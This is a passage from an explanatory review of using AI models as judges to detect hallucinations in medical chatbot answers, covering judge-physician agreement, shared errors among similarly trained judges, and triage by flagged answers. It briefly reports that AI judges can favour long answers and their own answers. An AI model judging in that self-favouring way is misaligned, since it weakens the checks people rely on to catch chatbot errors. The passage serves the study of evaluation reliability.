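In the watermark study, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with Gemini slightly more than the physicians did (kappas of 0.80 and 0.50). The researchers take this as confirmation that both judges detect the same real errors, but it could also mean that they make some of the same mistakes. If a judge and a chatbot have learned the same false claim, the judge will probably accept it, and adding more judges with similar training may not help. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites evidence that judges can favour long answers and their own answers, although another study it cites found no bias towards length.

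Giving the judge a reference makes it rely less on memory, as the large gains in *MedHallu* suggest. But any fault in the reference, such as outdated advice, also carries over into its ratings.

Even a model that rates poorly can save people time if they use it to decide which answers to read first. In the mental health data, someone reading answers at random would have to read about 50 to find one hallucination. Someone reading only the answers GPT-5 flagged would find one in about every seven, but would miss the 85% of hallucinations that GPT-5 did not flag.
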